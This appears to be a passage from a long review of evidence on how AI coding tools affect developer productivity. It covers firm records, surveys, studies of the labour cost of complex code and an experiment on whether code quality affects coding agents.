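Over the period, the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of merged changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though this measure would miss code that works but is hard to maintain. The researchers did not measure finished projects or customer benefit, so it is unclear how much more useful software the firm got from doubling its pull requests.

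### How much of the doubling came from AI

The same company study is a good example of how much an estimate can depend on the method. The researchers based their estimates on 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 of whom never adopted the tools:

| Method | Estimated gain in pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| Raw change since early 2025 | +109% |
| Adopters against colleagues in the same month, with a gain that grows with use | +46% |
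| Adopters against colleagues in the same month, as one average step | +22% |
| Adopters against colleagues who have not adopted yet (two methods) | +14% and +18% |

The researchers prefer the 46% estimate. Neither of the two lowest estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level. Pull requests rose steeply in early 2026 for everyone, including developers with no recorded AI use, and the methods differ in how much of this shared rise they attribute to AI. AI might have caused the rise through AI reviewers that speed up everyone's work, for example, or through tools that the usage logs missed. The researchers estimate that, in total, AI multiplied the company's output of pull requests by between 1.5 and 2.09. The low estimates suggest that even 1.5 may be too high, though the methods behind them can understate a gain that keeps growing.

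The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their pull requests, average users gained 5–26%, and light users gained nothing. Productive people may use AI more because they have more work to give it, so this is weak evidence that using AI more would triple a light user's output. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to about $19 per pull request.

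Researchers also disagree about why the gains rise over time. Demirer and colleagues found that the effect of Claude Code rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and they attribute this mostly to better models rather than practice. At the software company, gains grew with each developer's accumulated use, and AI users did not pull further ahead of non-users after any of three model releases. But only 36 developers were still working without AI after the last release, too few for a precise comparison. Better models and practice probably both helped, but their effects are hard to separate in either data set.

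### Other records from companies

Suproteem Sarkar, who teaches finance and applied AI at the University of Chicago, studied what happened after Cursor added a coding agent to its editor in November 2024 and later made it the default way to generate code. The companies did not choose the timing of this change. According to RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, a newsletter summary of the study, Sarkar compared 24 organisations that had access to Cursor with 8 that did not. After the agent became the default, weekly merges rose by 39% relative to the comparison group. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports no significant rise in changes that developers soon reversed.

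Sarkar had usage data on 86,665 developers at 1,000 organisations, but the 39% comes from only 32 of those organisations. The comparison group had eight, so one or two that happened to have a slow quarter could change the result a lot. The data came from Cursor, which also publicised the study. In *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a post on Cursor's website, Schulz adds that experienced developers wrote more plans before coding and seemed more proficient with agents.

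Another approach is to compare developers with themselves. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, used 43 weeks of data on 16,223 engineers in Microsoft's cloud and AI organisation. They estimate that an engineer completed 40.5% more pull requests in weeks of heaviest Copilot use than in weeks without it, for the same coding time. This comparison removes lasting differences in skill, and holding coding time fixed removes much of the effect of busy weeks. The estimate could still reflect differences between tasks, because an engineer may use Copilot heavily in a week of small, routine fixes, which would produce many pull requests anyway, and hardly at all in a week spent on one difficult bug. It also compares the two extremes of use, so the gain in a typical week is probably smaller.

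All of these studies count pull requests, but an increase in pull requests does not mean that developers saved a proportional amount of time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used language models to judge the engineering effort behind changes to OpenAI's Codex repository. It treats the resulting estimate of time saved as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else.

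### Employment after adoption

Chen and Stratton also looked at whether firms employed fewer people after adopting AI. They counted all employees from LinkedIn profiles and engineers from active Jellyfish accounts, and found no significant change in either. For agents, their estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment and 13.8% in engineering employment.

The bound for all employees is tight but not very informative about engineers. In an illustrative firm of 1,000 people, including 150 engineers, 2.9% of the staff is 29 people and 13.8% of the engineers is about 21. The firm could have cut 15 engineers, a tenth of them, without contradicting either estimate. The data also miss slower changes because they end in March 2026, roughly a year after agents became common.

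Firms could reduce headcount slowly by hiring less. For example, if a firm with 100 engineers normally replaces the ten who leave each year but starts hiring 30% fewer people, it still has 97 engineers after a year. Chen and Stratton's estimate for engineers is too imprecise to detect a drop that small, though large, sudden cuts across the industry would probably have appeared in the data.

### Why the estimates differ

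| Study | Comparison | Code and tools | Pull requests | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demirer and colleagues | Individual developers | Public code, interactive agents, 2025 | +65% | Releases +20% |
| Chen and Stratton | Whole firms | Company code, agents up to March 2026 | +23% | Jira tasks and projects, at most +12% |
| Sarkar | Whole organisations | Company code, Cursor's agent | +39% | not measured |
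| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | Developers at one company | Company code, Cursor and Claude Code, 2025–26 | +46% | not measured |
| Heilman and colleagues | The same engineer in different weeks | Microsoft code, Copilot | +40% | not measured |

Much of the gap between the first two rows could come from how each defines adoption. When a firm buys an agent, many of its developers use it rarely or not at all. If 35% of them took it up and each opened 65% more pull requests, the firm's total would rise by 23%, the same increase Chen and Stratton found. They also think uneven take-up explains why their estimates are lower than others. The individual figure is more useful to a developer who plans to use an agent seriously, and the firm figure to a company about to buy licences for everyone.

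Public and private code also differ. The typical agent adopter in Demirer and colleagues' data had made only two or three public commits a week, so many adopters were probably hobbyists or people whose main work is elsewhere. People who work alone can merge changes without waiting for a colleague. A developer who moves some of her work from private to public projects after adopting an agent would also look more productive in these data without producing more. Company code has more reviewers and more history. At the company that doubled its pull requests, adopting AI raised them by 44% in repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% increase was not significantly different from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

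The generation of the tool makes the largest difference within each study. Agents increased the number of pull requests about six times as much as autocomplete did in the GitHub data, and between four and five times as much as assistants did in the Jellyfish data. A figure for "AI coding tools" that mixes these generations therefore depends mostly on when the researchers collected their data. The most recent of these records end in April 2026, before several newer generations of models came out.

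## Surveys and self-reported gains

Activity records measure what developers produce, but they rarely show why someone used AI for a task, what got in the way, or whether the work would have happened without AI. Researchers can ask developers about all of this in surveys. Many surveys also include a question about how much faster AI has made people, which is much harder to answer.

### METR's survey of technical workers

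Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded. Only 87 respondents were software engineers. Most of the others were academics and PhD students (129), researchers (71) or founders and managers (48).

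METR asked about value in three ways:

- how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of the respondent, all without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement
- what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI

Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the last, but respondents' answers to the two questions were noticeably inconsistent. METR also expected larger numbers for copies than for months, because splitting one person's work among several people wastes effort, but did not clearly find this. About two-thirds of respondents gave answers with at least one warning sign, such as working hours that added up to far more than 100%, though METR considered only ten people's answers bad enough to remove.

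METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent estimated a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027.

### A dashboard that nobody needed

Gains in speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people do. Suppose a developer spends 39 hours of her week on her usual work, at her usual speed, and one hour having an agent build an interactive dashboard that would have taken her 20 hours by hand. That week's work would have taken 59 hours without AI instead of 40, so she can truthfully report that she worked about 1.5 times as fast. If nobody needs the dashboard, she produced slightly less value than in a normal week, because she lost an hour of useful work. If the dashboard is worth as much as three hours of her usual work, she produced 42/40 of her usual value, a gain of 5%.

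A few such projects can produce a very large speed figure. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. Even if AI speeds up nothing else, this person works 3.9 times as fast.

The reported median speedup of three times can't apply to the whole job people did before AI. By Amdahl's law, a threefold speedup would require AI to eliminate at least two-thirds of their working time, but writing, testing and debugging code take up about a quarter to a third of a typical developer's week. Respondents were probably thinking of the tasks they now use AI for.

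People often seem to use AI for work they would not have done by hand. In an internal Anthropic survey, staff said that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened otherwise. METR cites this survey in a separate study, for which a researcher collected 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven colleagues in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same output. Across the seven colleagues, the estimates were 1.5 to 13 times the time they had spent. The colleague with the highest ratio ran more than two agents at once on average.

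The researcher treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, partly because the sessions leave out everything people do without AI. The language model's time estimates also tended to be longer than people's. Several of the colleagues estimated their own speedup for the same days, and all their estimates were lower than the model's. Self-reports are therefore not always the most optimistic estimates.

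### METR's reasons for doubt

Respondents to METR's survey are not typical developers. Half of them regularly used Claude Code. METR found them through GitHub, university and conference directories, its staff's contacts and the social network X. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. METR paid about 70% of respondents, $200 on average, which may have drawn some people with weaker views.

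METR's own employees reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They may have been more careful in their estimates because they knew that participants in METR's 2025 trial had felt faster while working more slowly. Alternatively, they may have overreacted to that result, or their work may suit AI less well. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

METR also examined the seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It was able to look at public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating their gains. Two others made claims that did not match what METR believes agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thinks the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

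As a further check, METR asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of salary, roughly what one would expect from people who find the tools very useful. METR considers this weak evidence because a language model estimated the salaries, some respondents offered more than their entire wage, and employers get most of the benefit of employees' extra output.

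### Satisfied without saving much time

Developers at the bank BNY Mellon reported much smaller gains. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,989 responses (2,898 elsewhere in the paper) to a company survey about GitHub Copilot and on interviews with 11 developers and managers. The study did not cover coding agents.

Of respondents, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week (2.5% of a 40-hour week). The correlation between satisfaction and time saved was only 0.34. Nearly 400 developers were very satisfied despite saving at most about half an hour a week, while more than 100 saved over two hours and were neutral or dissatisfied. Satisfaction scores are therefore a poor measure of productivity.

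The interviews give some idea of what else matters to developers. Chen and colleagues grouped the answers into six factors:

| Factor | What interviewees described |
|---|---|
| Self-sufficiency | Fewer interruptions to ask colleagues or search the web |
| Frustration and mental effort | Less routine work, but repeated prompts to get a correct answer |
| Speed and quality of finished tasks | Tests that used to take a day, done in an hour |
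| Ease of code review | Quick summaries for senior reviewers, but poorly tested code from juniors |
| Technical expertise | Easier access to new topics, but less practice at finding faults |
| Ownership of the work | Less knowledge of where to look when something breaks |

The researchers say existing measures of developer productivity mostly ignore the last two. Both affect how much work the code will take later, so asking developers how many hours they saved this week doesn't capture them. Interviewees also got little help from Copilot when improving old code, because most of that work is understanding what to change. One estimated that reading takes 70–80% of the time and writing 10–20%. The interviews covered only eleven people at one bank, so they can't show how common any of this is, but Shen and Tamkin's experiment supports the worry about expertise.

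The highest answer that BNY Mellon's developers could choose was "2+ hours per week". Atlassian, which makes Jira, used a much higher threshold of ten or more hours in its own survey. According to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026), the share of developers who said that AI saved them that much time fell from 68% in 2025 to 26% in 2026. AI's share of new code rose steeply over roughly the same period, so it is hard to believe that the tools became so much less useful. Developers' expectations may have risen, or different people may have answered. Harris (2026), in *‘Speeding up coding alone won’t translate into business outcomes’*, reports growing frustration with AI tools among the developers Atlassian surveyed. Whatever the reason, such a large drop in one year makes the figure an unreliable measure of time saved.

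Managers might give better estimates, and METR recommends asking them or a company's productivity researchers. In Atlassian's survey, engineering leaders reported spending more time than developers did managing and correcting AI output, so they may notice extra work that developers miss.

### Adoption and trust

Surveys are more reliable on whether people use AI at all, because respondents only have to remember what they did. The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow runs one of the largest surveys of developers. The share of respondents who use AI rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) gives 83% for 2026. Among people who use coding assistants or agents, 73% use them every day.

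The last step in that series is the least certain. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow changed the question in 2026, from AI in the "development process" to AI in the respondent's "role at work". Respondents also choose to take part, and most hear about the survey through Stack Overflow's own site, blog and emails. Responses fell from 49,009 in 2025 to 30,903 in 2026. Many developers now ask an AI instead of visiting the site, so the survey may increasingly miss the heaviest AI users.

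Trust is harder to compare between years. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output, up from 31% the year before, but the two surveys offered different answers. In 2025, respondents said how far they trusted or distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, and ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) puts the result at 46% distrust and 33% trust. These were the options in 2026:

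| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or no AI use | 0.5% |

The 87% includes everyone in the first three rows and the fifth. Someone who trusts AI only when the output is easy to check could well have ticked "distrust" a year earlier. Counting only the people who trust AI for many tasks gives 23%, which would be a fall. Trust probably did rise somewhat, though. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) gives a better comparison, in which the share of developers who strongly agreed that accuracy was a concern with agents fell from 57% in 2025 to 47% in spring 2026, and the share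 for security fell from 56% to 44%.

Stack Overflow also asked what developers use AI for. Its blog post *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) gives 67% for generating code in areas they know well, 61% for debugging and 20% for deploying, running or troubleshooting live systems. In METR's 2025 trial, AI slowed developers down most on familiar work. Better tools may have changed that, or developers may be choosing tasks where they can easily check the result, even if AI saves them little time.

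### Throughput and stability

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys technology workers about how their teams deliver software. It distinguishes throughput, such as how often a team releases changes and how quickly they reach users, from instability, such as how many changes cause failures. In June and July 2025, DORA (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 people and found that 90% used AI at work and more than 80% believed it had made them more productive. Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025) adds that 59% of respondents reported a positive effect on code quality, 24% trusted AI "a lot" or "a great deal", and 30% trusted it a little or not at all.

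In DORA's 2024 data, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower delivery throughput and 7.2% lower delivery stability, according to DX Coach's *AI Impact Brief*. Harvey (2025), summarising the 2025 results in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI use was associated with higher throughput, but often still with lower stability. Harvey, who works on DORA, told TechTarget that it is normal for throughput to improve before stability with a new technology, because teams feel pressure to move faster first.

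These are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire. DORA's *Survey Questions* asks how much people have relied on AI in the last three months, from "not at all" to "a great deal", and respondents may interpret that scale differently. Teams that adopt AI heavily may also differ in other ways. The main conclusion of the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) is that AI amplifies the strengths of good organisations and the problems of struggling ones. That is plausible, but the same caution applies, since well-run teams might report good results with any new tool.

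Activity data also suggest that more work is being started than finished. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* compares DORA's survey with the company's own records, in which developers with AI completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests while organisation-wide delivery stayed flat. CircleCI, a build-and-test company, analysed 22 million automated runs from August 2026. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) reports that runs on unmerged work had risen 40% on a typical day since the first quarter, but that most teams were not shipping faster. The success rate of runs on the shared codebase had recovered from a five-year low, however, which suggests that stability is improving.

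Gains may also take time to appear. In a May 2026 report on the return on AI investment, DORA predicted a dip in productivity for the first one to three months before output rises, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026).

### Comparing surveys with trials and records

The best test of a self-reported gain is to measure the same people's output. METR knows of only one study that has compared the two on the same measure, its own 2025 trial. METR's survey gives a looser comparison for the same period. Respondents recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, which is close to the 1.25 times that the trial's developers estimated afterwards and far from the 0.84 times that the researchers measured.

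For late 2025 and early 2026, the estimates are:

| Source | Measure | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey | Speed, self-reported | 3× |
| METR's survey | Value, self-reported | 1.4× to 2× |
| METR's second trial | Speed on assigned tasks | 1.04× (new developers), 1.22× (returning) |
| Chen and Stratton | Pull requests per firm, with agents | 1.23× |
| Chen and Stratton | Finished tasks and projects per firm | at most 1.12× |
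| *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* | Pull requests per developer | 1.14× to 1.46× |

Some of the gap comes from who and what each study covers. METR's survey attracted keen AI users, its second trial missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and the firm-level records include people who hardly use agents. If only 35% of a firm's engineers used agents, a 12% rise in finished tasks would mean a gain of about 34% for each user, just below the lowest survey median. But if every user's work had doubled in value, the firm's output would have risen by 35%, which is inconsistent with the Jira records unless the extra value came from better work rather than more of it. For regular users in early 2026, a gain of 10% to 50% fits most of this evidence.

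## What complex code cost in labour before AI tools

In the upkeep example, the number of developers a team needed depended heavily on maintenance hours per unit of code. Researchers have been trying for decades to measure how many of those hours come from the code's complexity, and the main studies all use data from before coding agents.

### Extra hours for similar work

The best figures in actual hours come from *Software Complexity and Software Maintenance Costs* (Banker, Datar and colleagues, 1990; journal version 1993). The paper analysed 65 maintenance projects that a large American bank completed between 1985 and 1987 on 17 of its systems. All the systems were written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. An average project took about 1,000 hours and changed or added about 5,400 lines. The hours came from billing records rather than estimates from memory.

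The researchers measured each system's complexity by the average size of its modules (separate files of code), the average size of its procedures (named blocks within a module), and the share of statements that jump to a distant part of the module. They then estimated how these measures affected hours, adjusting for factors including project size, the developers' skill and their experience with the system.

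Projects took the least labour when procedures averaged about 45 statements, and each statement above or below that average added about 15 hours to an average project. Each extra percentage point of distant jumps added about 140 hours. Projects with larger modules took slightly less labour, probably because developers had fewer files to keep consistent. Projects on the more complex systems cost about 35% more than the bank's average project, and the researchers attribute about 30% of the bank's maintenance costs to complexity.

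These estimates are less precise than they look. The model has 14 explanatory terms for 65 projects, and the complexity scores vary across only 17 systems because each score describes a whole system. The bank's systems from the mid-1970s were also generally known to be badly designed, so the measured cost of complexity may include the effects of anything else old systems have in common, such as poor documentation.

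A file can also be simple in itself but hard to change because of its connections to other files. In his MIT dissertation, *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, Sturtevant (2013) studied this in eight releases of a commercial C++ product from a company he calls Iron Bridge. He traced which files depend on which others, directly or through other files. "Core" files depend on many others and have many others depending on them, while "peripheral" files have few connections in either direction. The core grew from 35% of the files in the first release to 49% in the eighth.

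Sturtevant then followed 178 developers over these releases to see whether the same person wrote fewer lines when more of their work was in the core. Comparing people with themselves matters because Iron Bridge may have given its best developers the hardest files. He estimates that a typical developer would produce 5,359 lines per release working only in the periphery and 3,594 working only in the core, or 33% fewer.

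Sturtevant's abstract gives the drop as 50%, more than his models predict. Even for a developer who only builds features or only fixes bugs, the predicted drop is 43–44%. These figures assume the same mix of work in the core and the periphery. He expects the real loss to be larger, because core files have more bugs and developers write far fewer lines when they fix bugs than when they build features. If the share of lines written for bug fixes were 10 to 20 percentage points higher in the core, his overall model would give a drop of 40–46%. A change to a core file may achieve more per line, though, so the loss in useful work may be smaller. Some core tasks would probably also be hard however well the company had organised the code.

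The age of the files mattered even more than their connections. In the same model, a developer working only in files less than two years old would write about 78% more lines than one working only in older files. Some of that gap exists because a new file starts empty, so developers can add a lot of code without first working out what is already there.

### Longer tasks and more defects

Tornhill and Borg (2022), in *Code Red*, used a much wider sample of 39 company codebases with 30,737 files in 14 languages. They scored every file with CodeHealth, counting files at 8 or above as Healthy (the current threshold is 9). To measure time, they took the period from when a developer marked a Jira task as in progress to the last commit for that task, and counted it towards each file that the commits changed. These are their results, with minutes converted into 24-hour days:

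| | Healthy | Warning | Alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of files | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Average time per task | 5.4 days | 9.7 days | 12.2 days |
| Longest task, on average | 10 days | 24 days | 90 days |
| Defects per file | 0.25 | 0.94 | 3.70 |

Tasks in Alert files took 124% longer than tasks in Healthy ones, and Alert files had 15 times as many defects. But the task times are elapsed times, not hours of labour, and a task may spend days waiting for an answer while the developer works on something else. Tornhill and Borg also did not adjust for file size or how often developers changed each file. A file that changes every week will collect more defects than one that changes once a year, and is also more likely to have had one very long task.

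The 124% also applies only to the 1% of files in the Alert band. If every file had taken as little time as the Healthy ones, the average time per file would have been only 9% lower. But developers do more work on bad files, and the Alert files had about 12% of the defects. With each band weighted by its defects instead of its number of files, the average would fall by about a quarter.

The sample came from customers of CodeScene, where Tornhill works, and he and Borg do not say in the paper how they chose those customers. They accept that causation could run the other way, because repeated hurried bug fixes can make good code worse. They also cite a study by Lenarduzzi and colleagues that found no link between the time to resolve tasks and the number of rule violations reported by SonarQube, Sonar's code-analysis tool. That study used a different quality score and counted the time tasks waited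 before anyone started them, so the two results may not conflict.

### Does better code come first?

Developers who are getting a lot done may have time to clean up their code, so fast work could cause good code instead of the reverse. A study at Google used changes over time to try to separate the two. Cheng, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2022), in *What Improves Developer Productivity at Google?*, had data on 2,139 engineers who had answered the same survey twice, three quarters of a year apart. Their model is

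y_it = α_i + λ_t + β·D_it + ε_it

where y_it is how productive engineer i felt at time t, α_i is everything about the engineer that stays the same, such as education, λ_t is anything that affects everyone at that time, such as annual bonuses, D_it is the set of factors they tested, such as code quality, and ε_it is everything else. Subtracting the first survey from the second removes α_i:

Δy_it = Δλ_t + β·ΔD_it + Δε_it

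Only engineers whose ratings of both code quality and productivity changed provide evidence of a link between the two, so an engineer who rates everything highly doesn't make code quality look important.

Cheng and colleagues tested 39 factors and found that engineers' satisfaction with their project's code quality had the strongest link to how productive they felt. Going from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied" was associated with a 10.5% rise in self-rated productivity.

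The researchers used activity logs from 3,389 engineers to test whether satisfaction with code quality or productivity rose first. A rise of the same size in satisfaction was followed by a 10% fall in the active coding time for a typical change, and a 12% fall in the time between starting a change and sending it for review. They found no sign that rising productivity led to higher satisfaction.

The order of events is less clear than this suggests. The measurement periods for the two changes both began in the third quarter of 2018 and ended only one quarter apart, so they mostly overlap. According to the dates in the paper, the reverse test measured the change in code quality over a period that ended before the productivity period did, which would make the test almost meaningless. The dates may be a misprint, since they don't fit the survey's schedule of once every three quarters. The method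 also can't rule out something that changed for one team and not others, such as a new manager who cleaned up the code and cut meetings.

The study is still the best evidence of the four that better code makes developers faster, because it controls for lasting differences between people and measures time with logs. Its effect is far smaller than 124%, even for a change from very dissatisfied to very satisfied.

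### Time that developers say they lose

The 23% estimate of developers' time lost to technical debt comes from Besker, Martini and Bosch (2018), who had developers report their wasted time over a longer period. Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, cite a 2019 follow-up that also gives 23%. Tornhill and Borg cite an earlier estimate of 36% from the same research group, based on a survey and 32 interviews. In that study, developers lost most of the time to understanding and measuring the debt.

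To answer such a question, a developer has to imagine how long the work would have taken in cleaner code, as participants in METR's first trial had to imagine working without AI. The answers also leave out any time the shortcuts saved. A team that saved 200 hours by launching early and later lost 300 is only 100 hours worse off.

A white paper from the payments company Stripe gives an even higher figure of 42%, which Tornhill and Borg quote in their abstract. The figure comes from a survey, and Stripe sells software to developers and so benefits from the idea that they waste a lot of time. I would not use the figure to estimate headcount.

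### Where the extra hours go

Developers spend much of the extra time reading code. Tornhill and Borg cite research in which developers spent about 60% of their time understanding code, and an experiment by Politowski and colleagues in which badly tangled code took 39.5% longer to understand. If both figures applied to the same developer, the tangled code would make the whole job about 24% longer, not counting any extra time for writing or testing.

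A change to one file can also break others. Suppose that file A uses file B, B uses C, C uses D, and D uses E. A change to E could break the other four files, while a change to A can't break any of them. On average, a change puts two other files at risk. If someone then makes E use A, the files form a loop and a change to any of them puts all four others at risk, which doubles the average amount of checking. Sturtevant points out that such loops can cross team boundaries and can't be seen by reading a single file. One developer can tidy up a complicated function alone, but several teams may have to cooperate to break a loop. This may be why he found that the complexity of individual functions had no significant effect on developers' total output, although it was associated with more bugs.

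Fixing bugs adds more work. Sturtevant estimates that a core file needs 3.4 times as many bug fixes as a peripheral file of the same size and age, and that a core file with a highly complicated function needs about eight times as many as a peripheral file with only simple functions.

Complex code is easier to work on for people who already know it. In Sturtevant's data, doubling a developer's years at the company was associated with about 43% more lines of bug fixes per release, but had no statistically significant effect on feature work. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which low CodeHealth slowed developers most when they had written little of the code themselves. A firm therefore can't fully replace an experienced maintainer with a new hire who is just as skilled.

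Sturtevant also found that developers who worked in the core were more likely to leave. His model predicts that 31% of those who worked only in the core would leave during the period he studied, compared with 2% of those who worked only in the periphery. But only 17 of the 108 developers in this analysis left, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The core may also attract the best developers, who get the most offers from other firms.

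*Software Development Practices, Software Complexity, and Software Maintenance Performance* (1998) examined 29 projects on 23 COBOL applications at a large retailer. It linked the use of code generators, an earlier form of automation that writes code from a description, to more complex software.

### From percentages to developer-years

Suppose a firm has 100 developers and a product like Iron Bridge's, where about 70% of new lines go into the core. Sturtevant's model predicts 4,043 lines per developer per release at that share, and 4,373 if a redesign cut it to 50%. The firm could then produce the same number of lines with 4,043/4,373 × 100 ≈ 92.5 developers, saving 7.5 developer-years a year. If 15 people spent two years on the redesign, it would use 30 developer-years of labour, which the firm would take another four years to recover.

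The other studies give very different savings for the same firm:

| Source | Assumption | Developer-years saved per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Active coding is 15% of the week and gets 10% shorter | 1.5 |
| Sturtevant | The core's share of new lines falls from 70% to 50% | 7.5 |
| Banker and colleagues | 30 developers do upkeep, and complexity causes 30% of it | 9 |
| Besker and colleagues | The firm recovers all the time lost to technical debt | 23 |

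The Google figure is probably too low because it leaves out time spent reading and debugging. The last two figures are too high as targets because no firm can remove all complexity. A major clean-up might free about 5–10% of developers' time at a firm with ordinarily messy code, and more at one with a badly tangled product.

The firm could then cut seven or eight jobs, or keep everyone and build features it had been putting off. In the short run, complex code also makes it harder to speed up development by hiring, because new engineers take longer to learn the code and take up the time of the few people who know it.

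### Why firms keep old systems

Many firms will reasonably leave the code alone when a redesign takes two years and then another four to recover its cost. The savings are uncertain, the redesign may fail, and the firm may replace the product before then. Sturtevant notes that some complexity is worth its cost, for example because it makes a program faster, and that even unwanted complexity may cost more to remove than to keep. Iron Bridge did eventually start to split its product into separate modules.

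Some firms also neglect clean-ups that would save them money. Tornhill and Borg cite a study of 15 large software organisations in which some managers refused to fund clean-up work because they couldn't see the benefit. In another study, only 10% of 1,831 participants said their business manager actively managed technical debt. The cost of a redesign appears in this year's budget, while the cost of complexity is spread over hundreds of tasks that each take a little longer.

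Companies that keep old systems also continue to need people who can run them. Banker and colleagues quote a 1986 estimate that the world had more than 50 billion lines of COBOL and that maintaining COBOL programs took 60% of what businesses spent on computing. A bank can't stop processing payments when its COBOL programmers retire, so it will pay a lot to keep the remaining ones if few young developers learn the language. None of these studies measured pay or vacancies for such skills, so the size of the pay premium is unclear.

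A shortage of people who know a particular system is probably harder to fix than a shortage of COBOL programmers. A good programmer can learn COBOL in a course, but the reason for an odd rule in a 1970s loan program may be known only to someone who has maintained it for twenty years. Sturtevant expects developers in the core to be the hardest to replace, because the work takes more skill and longer to learn. These developers can have secure, well-paid jobs even while the firm hires fewer programmers overall, at least until it replaces the system or finds a cheaper way to recover what they know, which AI-driven migrations are meant to provide.

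## How codebase quality affects what AI tools deliver

Complex code takes people longer to change, mainly because it is harder to understand. Coding agents now do much of the reading needed to understand code. If messy code hampers agents too, AI will save the least labour in the old systems that need the most work, and firms will have another reason to clean those systems up.

The main experiments on this question come from people with a stake in the answer. SonarSource and CodeScene sell tools that measure code quality, and each employs at least one author of the studies that use its tool.

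### One program in two versions

In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), who both work for SonarSource, gave an agent the same tasks in a clean and a messy version of the same program. The two versions had to have the same behaviour, architecture and external dependencies. Such pairs of repositories don't occur naturally, so the researchers had agents make six.

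Three pairs started from private SonarSource codebases with few rule violations. Agents made these worse by copying logic, folding small functions into large ones and adding code that never runs. The other three started from public open-source projects with many violations, which agents fixed. In both cases, the agents reran the program's tests to check that its behaviour had not changed. In the most extreme pair, the clean version had 94 violations and the messy one 2,825. Using private codebases also reduced the risk that the model had seen the code in training.

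The researchers then prepared 33 tasks. Fourteen required changes in several modules, and thirteen involved a single very complicated function or class. The other six were controls, simple jobs in code that was the same in both versions. The task descriptions covered only what a user of the program would see, so the agent had to find the right files itself. In one task, it had to label a timer with the step at which a job launch had failed. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, attempted every task ten times in each version, for a total of 660 runs.

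The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in clean code and 92.1% in messy code. These are the differences in the clean version relative to the messy one:

| Tasks | Pass rate | Input tokens | Returns to files already edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 33 | −0.9 points | −7% | −34% |
| Several modules (14) | −2.6 points | −11% | −51% |
| One complicated function or class (13) | +0.1 points | +2% | −20% |
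| Controls (6) | none | +4% | too few to compare |

Output tokens fell by 8.5%. When an agent returned to a file it had edited, the researchers interpreted this as a sign that it was unsure about its edit.

The token saving is less certain than the averages suggest. The clean version used fewer tokens in 16 of the 27 tasks that were not controls, and chance alone would produce a result at least that favorable 22% of the time. Token use also differed by 4% in the controls, where there should have been no difference. Across ten runs of the same task in the same code, the highest input token count was typically 2.5 times the lowest.

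Much of the saving also came from a few of the pairs. In one private pair, the clean version used 29% fewer input tokens, while in three others it used 1–5% more. The first pair had by far the largest gap in cognitive complexity. Its messy version had more than six times as much per line as its clean version, compared with at most about twice as much in the other three. Clean code may therefore reduce token use only when the gap in complexity is large, though one pair isn't enough to establish this.

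When Trivedi and Schmitt evened out the number of comments in those four pairs, the clean version did better in three, by 9–31%. This suggests extra comments had been hiding part of the benefit. But they made many of these edits by hand and ran each task only five times, so they don't claim the true effect is larger than 7%.

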